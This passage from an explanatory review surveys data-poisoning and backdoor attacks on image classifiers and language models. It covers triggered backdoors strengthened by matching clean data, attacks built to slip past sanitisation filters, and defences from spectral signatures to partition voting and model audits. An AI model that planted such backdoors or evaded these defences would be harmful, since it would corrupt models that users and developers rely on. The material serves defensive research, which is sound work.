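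They found the same pattern in three experiments that did not involve subliminal learning.

| Poison | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists by a German-speaking teacher | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | The name Michael | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
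| Answers that cheat a grading test | An instruction to pass the test by any means | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | The patch | Reading a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Training on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%.

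Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that poison alone leaves it unclear whether the behaviour goes with the number format or the name, because every poisoned example is a list of numbers and also mentions Michael. The format is more prominent, so training links German to it, and that link has no effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists for other users rule out the format as the cause, which leaves the name. The tagged cows in Section 1 similarly depended on clean data, because the photographs of camels on sand made the tag useful.

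They put this into a formula for the strength of the backdoor,

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c reflect how readily the model links the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 0.03. With only 500 poisoned lists, even 100,000 clean ones give no more than 0.25.

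The experiments mostly fit the formula. No student answered in German when the researchers removed the names or when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions. In the cheating experiment, however, one set of general instructions raised misalignment slightly, to 9.7%. The formula also fails to predict that Gemma-3 could learn to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

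Clean data therefore strengthens a backdoor only under fairly narrow conditions. The poison must have a trigger, the clean data must closely resemble the poison but lack the trigger, and there must be enough poison for the model to learn from but too little to work alone. If the poison already works alone, adding clean data tends to confine the behaviour to prompts with the trigger. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, 90 poisoned examples made a model adopt a persona on every prompt, and adding 3,000 harmless examples restricted the persona to prompts with the trigger. Too much clean data can weaken even a poison with a trigger, once the average training batch contains less than one poisoned example.

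### Accidents and attackers

Many of these effects could happen without an attacker. A company might fine-tune a model on its own workplace advice and never test the model's politics. A developer might train a student on the output of a teacher with an undetected fault. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers now combine the outputs of several specialised models, so if one model had a fault, the others could provide the clean contrast. The student might then show the fault only in the faulty model's specialism.

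An attacker who pays to fine-tune a model through a company's online service controls all of the fine-tuning data. Graham and colleagues' test is realistic for this attacker, since their data passed the provider's own checks. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* considers the same route, in which a customer could use a small, unremarkable-looking dataset to produce a broadly misaligned model. The victims would be the people who later used that customer's product.

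An outsider who wants to corrupt someone else's model has a harder task. Number lists work only if the victim uses the same base model as the attacker and trains on large amounts of meaningless text. Phantom Transfer is more plausible because it works across model families and its data looks like a useful public dataset, but the victim would have to train on that data with little else mixed in. The selected preference pairs of Aden-Ali and colleagues have a similar limitation.

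Clarke and colleagues come closest to testing an attacker who supplies only a small part of the data. About 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, or 0.5%, were enough for their Qwen3-8B model to start learning German. The attacker would need to know what the rest of the data looked like, which is easy if it is public, and would have to put the trigger into later prompts. The researchers made both the poisoned and the clean data themselves, and the language models they tested had at most 8 billion weights. They did not test pretraining, where a few hundred examples would be a far smaller share of the data and little of the surrounding text would match them.

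## Finding, removing and outvoting poisoned examples

Since a trigger can look just like a natural feature (Section 2), a defence has to assume something about how poisons differ from the rest of the data. The first defences assumed that poisons look unusual. Later ones looked for unusual patterns in a network's features, or limited the harm from poisons that got through. Most of these defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for and worse against attacks that broke their assumptions.

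### Discarding outliers

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two simple filters for a classifier with two classes. The sphere filter discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their own class, which is the average of that class's examples. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line through the two classes' centres.

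The researchers wanted to bound the damage from any possible attack, not just measure the damage from a few. Suppose an attacker adds ε poisons for every clean example. For any weights θ, the total loss divided by the number of clean examples is at most

U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of any example that passes the filter)

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so that loss can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. The loss on the clean data alone is lower still. A defender who finds weights with a small U(θ) therefore has an approximate upper limit on the harm from poisoning. This limit holds if losses on training and test data are similar and the filter keeps the clean examples that matter. The argument applies to linear classifiers but not to deep networks.

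With centres computed from clean data only, the filters worked well on two sets of pictures, handwritten 1s and 7s and the dog-and-fish features from Section 3. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave the attacker many ways to make poison that passed the filter.

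A real defender has to compute the centres from data that may include the poisons. Suppose a class has 100 genuine examples centred on 0, and the filter discards anything more than 3 units from the centre. An attacker adds 30 poisons, all at 3.9. The centre moves to 30 × 3.9 / 130 = 0.9, so the poisons are exactly 3 units away and pass. The filter now discards genuine examples below −2.1. In the experiments, the poisons also rotated the line between the two centres, which let them lie even further out. With 30% poison, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% or less, both datasets were still safe.

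*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), by the same three researchers, presents attacks designed to get past filters. They tested the attacks against five filters, including ones that look for examples with distant neighbours or a high training loss. The poisoned examples lie close together, so each has near neighbours, and a model that fits one tends to fit them all, which keeps the loss low. The attacker also searches only among examples that the filter would accept. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

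Koh and colleagues point out that a set of trusted examples would make filtering easier, but it may be expensive or impossible to collect. A defender with a large enough set could train on that alone. Clean-label poisons might also get into the trusted set, since people don't notice them.

### Spectral signatures

A small stamp hardly changes a picture's pixels, but a network that has learned to rely on the stamp responds to it strongly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this response to find the stamped pictures:

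1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poisons included.
2. For each class, record every picture's position in feature space and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these positions vary most.
4. Give each picture a score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisons the defender expects at most.
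6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose clean pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of a class consists of poisons whose centre lies 12 units away. The variance in the direction of the poisons is then

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.84

This is far more than in any other direction, so step 3 finds this direction. The class average has moved 0.6 units towards the poisons, so a typical poison scores (12 − 0.6)² ≈ 130. A clean picture 2 units out on the opposite side scores only (2 + 0.6)² ≈ 7.

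If only 0.5% of the class is poison, the variance in that direction is just 1.72. Clean pictures might easily vary more than that in some other direction, such as between light and dark backgrounds, and the method would then look in the wrong place. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate the two groups if

(distance between the group centres)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the poisons' share of the class. The rarer the poisons are, the further they have to stand out.

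The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark such as a single changed pixel, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In one run with 250 poisons, the method removed them all, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In the worst run they describe, 57 of 250 poisons remained, but the backdoor worked only 2.0% of the time. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class. It failed when they applied it to pixels instead of features.

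The defender doesn't know which class contains the poisons, so the procedure discards pictures from every class. If the defender expects at most 250 poisons, the procedure discards 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, most of them clean.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack that removes the separation the method needs, because its poisons contain no visible trigger and their features lie close to those of other pictures in the data. In the paper's test, the defence was given the poisoned class and allowed to flag 135 pictures, although there were only 100 poisons. It found no poisons for most pairs of classes, and about half of them at best.

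Researchers still use and adapt the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where backdoors worked every time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

### Asking the neighbours

Feature collision and the polytope attacks (Section 3) place correctly labelled frogs among the planes in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that removes such pictures. It finds the *k* nearest pictures to each training picture in feature space, and discards the training picture if the most common label among them differs from its own.

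The value of *k* matters because poisons often lie close together. With 50 poisons and a *k* of 20, all of a poison's neighbours might be other poisons, which would confirm its label. With a *k* of 101, at most 49 of the neighbours can be other poisons, so the planes around them outvote them. But if *k* is too large, the neighbourhood extends into other classes and the program discards good pictures. Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the number of pictures in a class. If the classes differ in size, they suggest first duplicating pictures in the smaller ones until all are equal.

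On CIFAR-10, the method found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean pictures. It found all 510 polytope poisons and discarded 4.3% of the clean pictures. None of the attacks succeeded after this filtering. A filter that discarded the pictures furthest from their class centre in feature space found 509 of the 510 polytope poisons, but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons.

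The researchers warn that the method may fail if poisons don't gather among pictures of another class. *MetaPoison*, published a few months later, made poisons that didn't gather this way, and poisons made by gradient matching don't have to.

### Mixing pictures and pruning gradients

Some defences change the training procedure instead of filtering the data first. In 2020 Borgnia and colleagues tested two strong forms of augmentation. Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label in proportion to area. Both greatly weakened poisons and backdoors without lowering accuracy, probably because a trigger or fine pattern then rarely appears in its original form with its full label. Ordinary flipping and cropping are less reliable, and they even strengthened one of Turner and colleagues' backdoors (Section 2).

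EPIC, introduced in 2022, groups training examples by their gradients during training and drops any that are far from a large group. The rationale is that an attack depends on a small number of especially effective poisons, whose gradients have moved away from the rest of their class. If so, a defence can work without finding every poison.

### A vote among models that share no data

The defences so far offer no guarantee about any particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one that holds for any kind of poison. The method divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. It assigns each example to a part using a hash function, a fixed formula computed from the example itself, so adding or removing an example changes only one part. Training must also be repeatable, so the method fixes the order of the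 examples and the random seed for each model.

Suppose 250 models classify a picture, with 140 votes for "cow", 60 for "camel" and the other 50 spread over other classes. One inserted or removed training example can affect only one model. At worst, that model changes its vote from "cow" to "camel", which reduces the lead by two. The lead is 80, so after 40 insertions or removals the vote could be 100 to 100. If the tie-breaking rule favours "cow", the answer is the same. If it favours "camel", only 39 changes are safe. In general, the answer can't change as long as the number of insertions and removals is at most

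⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a training picture counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version, which the hash may put in a different part. So 40 changes cover 20 altered pictures.

The defender doesn't need the clean dataset to use this guarantee. If the attacker made at most 40 changes, the clean dataset is at most 40 changes away from the one the defender has, and models trained on it would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee only rules out poisoning as the cause.

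The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half the test pictures are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
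| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

The digits are so easy that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. On CIFAR-10, using 250 models instead of 50 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, because the weaker models agreed with each other less often. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reaches about 94% accuracy.

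If the attacker can change only labels, dividing the training data among models lowers accuracy much less. All the models can then share features learned from every picture without its label, and only the labels have to be divided. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a guarantee against 392 changed labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried voting on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5% correctly, three models 35.9% and sixteen models 18.3%. Sixteen models can guarantee an answer against at most eight changes to the training data. Training all sixteen took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because the researchers used smaller networks for smaller parts of the data, but classifying new pictures took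 longer.

Voting often helps even when there are more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers. With 32 mislabelled pictures containing a large black square, the backdoor worked 70.3% of the time on the single model and 22.5% on the sixteen models voting together. With 128 such pictures, the rates were 95.0% and 83.5%. Each of the sixteen models was trained on the same share of poisoned examples as the single model but only a sixteenth as many, and Wang and Feizi found that the attack needed a certain number to work.

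*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if it uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. If the conjecture holds, better defences would have to come mainly from models that learn from less data.

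### Why voting is hard to extend to language models

In principle, voting should work well against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not (Section 7). If the training data were split among 16 models, each would get about 16 of the 250 documents, well below the 100 that failed.

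A guarantee against 250 inserted documents, however, would require at least 500 models that all agree. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight is enough for a model with 26 million weights. Five hundred models of that size could not match the abilities of one large model, because voting doesn't add knowledge that none of them has learned.

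Written answers are also hard to count as votes, because two models may give the same advice in different words. The models could instead vote on each next token, but then an attacker could redirect a 200-token answer by changing the outcome of just one of the 200 votes. Voting is more practical for a language model that is fine-tuned to choose from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". But the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, and all the models would share any backdoor from pretraining.

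### A few confirmed poisons

Many defences compare the suspect data with a set of examples that someone has checked and found clean. Han and colleagues cite a test in which five such defences all failed badly when less than 1% of the checked set was poisoned. One of them did worse than choosing at random when a single picture out of 100 in the checked set was poisoned.

In 2026 Han and colleagues published SAGE, which needs far fewer checked examples but includes confirmed poisons among them. In the main tests, the defender has 20 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, two from each class, and two poisons. SAGE first trains a network on a separate collection to place similar pictures close together. It then estimates the probability that each training picture *i* is a poison as

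Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(i, j))

The sums run over the 22 checked pictures, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture. The similarity sim is 1 when two pictures' feature vectors point in the same direction, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE discards the picture if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures. Each poison then counts e^(13 × 0.3) ≈ 49 times as much as a clean picture, and the result is 98 / (98 + 20) = 0.83. If the picture were equally similar to all 22, the result would be 2/22, or 0.09. SAGE learns only the positions of the 22 pictures, so it can't overfit to them.

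The table compares SAGE with three other defences on CIFAR-10, with 500 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned by changes of at most 8 levels. Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean, and the experimenters discarded the 1,000 ranked lowest.

| Defence | Bullseye poisons found | Pictures discarded | Gradient-matching poisons found | Pictures discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 500 | 847 | 482 | 844 |
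| Deep k-NN | 65 | 252 | 19 | 205 |
| Meta-Sift | 70 | 1,000 | 24 | 1,000 |
| EPIC | 448 | 9,243 | 58 | 19,405 |

Deep k-NN did far worse here than in its original tests, perhaps partly because the original feature-collision poisons contained faint copies of the target, while the changes here were much smaller. EPIC did worse than chance against gradient matching. Discarding 39% of the pictures at random would have removed about 194 poisons, more than EPIC removed.

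With SAGE, the bullseye attack never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time. But for gradient matching, the success rates are less informative than the counts of pictures discarded and poisons left. Deep k-NN discarded only 205 pictures and left 481 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%, and the network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 5 points. Losing 205 of 50,000 pictures should not have such a large effect. The defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other way, such as how they were trained, and that difference would also affect the rates reported for SAGE.

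SAGE was less effective against correctly labelled poisons with a trigger. It reduced the success rates of four such backdoors from 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. SPECTRE, a later version of spectral signatures, did slightly better than SAGE against one of them but hardly affected another, which still worked 90% of the time. A defence called FLARE reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the networks' accuracy fell to about 50%.

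The two confirmed poisons are also hard to get. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert who could recognise every poison would have to inspect about 200 random pictures to find two, and at 0.01% about 20,000. The method is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators already have some poisons. An attacker could respond by making the poisons less alike, so that having two of them would help little in finding the others. Han and colleagues did not test this, and they tested the method only on pictures.

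### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

A developer who notices a wrong answer can try to trace it to the training examples that caused it. Koh and Liang designed their influence functions for this purpose before using them to craft poisons (Section 3). In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion weights. OLMoTrace, a simpler text-search tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match its answer word for word.

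Search would work well for the scam addresses in Section 6, because a model can copy an address exactly only if it appears in the training data. Search can't find the cause of a preference for owls that a model learned from lists of numbers. Influence functions might, but if thousands of examples each contributed a little, no single one would stand out. With either tool, someone has to notice the bad behaviour first, and a backdoor may cause no bad behaviour until the attacker uses it.

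### Making a model forget

Once a developer has found the poisons, the sure remedy is to retrain the model without them. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers have developed *unlearning* methods, which adjust the finished model to remove the effect of chosen examples. One method continues training on the good data, and another raises the model's loss on the examples it should forget.

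In 2024 Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether several of these methods could undo poisoning. The researchers identified the poisoned examples in advance, which is an unusual advantage. The methods still failed to remove the effects of different kinds of attack on image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some of them had passed other tests, such as preventing an outsider from telling whether a certain example had been in the training data.

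Raising the network's loss on a clean-label poison may not undo the attack. A poisoned picture of a frog has the correct label, so raising the loss on it teaches the network to make mistakes about frogs, but doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary back to the other side of the target. Training on clean data may not help either, since most of it contains nothing that contradicts the planted behaviour.

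Even full retraining helps only if the developer has found enough of the poisoned examples. A developer who finds 100 of 350 poisoned documents and retrains without them still trains on the other 250, which was enough to poison the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Records of where data came from

Provenance controls record who supplied each piece of data, when, and what happened to it afterwards. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries published joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. They recommend choosing reliable sources, tracking provenance, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. The guidance also covers the risks from lapsed domains and edits timed to appear in a Wikipedia copy (Section 6).

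A signature shows that data hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that it was harmless at the time. Provenance records are still useful when the poison was there from the start. If the cats in hats from Section 2 all came from one new account, the developer could remove everything from that account without telling poisons from genuine pictures. To avoid this, an attacker would need many accounts or websites that look unconnected.

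Such records are easiest to keep for fine-tuning data, which usually comes from a few suppliers. Pretraining data comes from millions of websites, most of which don't sign their content.

### Examining the finished model

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences applied after training generally need white-box access and a small clean dataset. *Neural Cleanse*, an early example from 2019, looks for the smallest patch per class that would make an image classifier assign every picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a planted trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on any picture. It also needs a short list of possible outputs, which a language model doesn't have.

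Auditors check a language model by talking to it, searching its training data, and examining its internal activations. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the objective affected many of the model's answers without any trigger, so the test doesn't show that auditors would find a backdoor that stays inactive during the audit.

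Audits are most promising for harmless-looking text, which contains little that filters can detect. Draganov and colleagues found that Phantom Transfer survived their data-level defences (Section 8) and concluded that defenders should look more at the trained model. An auditor who compares a model before and after fine-tuning might detect the kind of shift in activations that Blank and colleagues found, but would still have to work out what it means.

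A single chosen target is much harder to find this way. The importer in Section 1 wants the model to misclassify one photograph, and an auditor who doesn't have that photograph has no particular reason to look there.

### Which poisons each defence can catch

The table shows what each method can do in principle if its conditions hold. "Triggered" means pictures or text with a visible trigger, whether or not the labels are correct.

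| Defence | Mislabelled | Clean-label, one target | Triggered | Harmless-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | Yes, if far from their class | Some | Only if the trigger makes them outliers | No |
| Spectral signatures | Yes, if they share a pattern | Rarely | Yes, if common enough and distinct in feature space | Unlikely, especially if all the data carry the trait |
| Deep k-NN | Yes | Yes, if they lie among another class | Mainly if mislabelled | No, because there are no class labels |
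| Strong augmentation | Weakens some | Weakens many | Weakens many | Not designed for text |
| Voting | Yes, up to the guaranteed number | Yes, up to the guaranteed number | Yes, up to the guaranteed number | Only for fixed answers and few poisons |
| SAGE | Yes, if similar to confirmed poisons | Yes, if similar to confirmed poisons | Partly | Untested |
| Tracing | Yes, after a visible error | Yes, after a visible error | Yes, once someone has seen the backdoor work | Difficult if the effect is spread over many examples |
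| Provenance | Yes, if the source is suspect or the data changed later | Same | Same | Same |
| White-box audit | If they cause a general change | Very unlikely | If the auditor can find the trigger or its traces | Possibly, if behaviour or activations shift |

Combining several methods seems sensible, but some attacks can still succeed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions. A defence designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another, and its success also depended on the model and how much safety training it had already had. They also found that entirely harmless examples could weaken a model's safety training, so a developer who had removed every poisoned example would still have to test the finished model.
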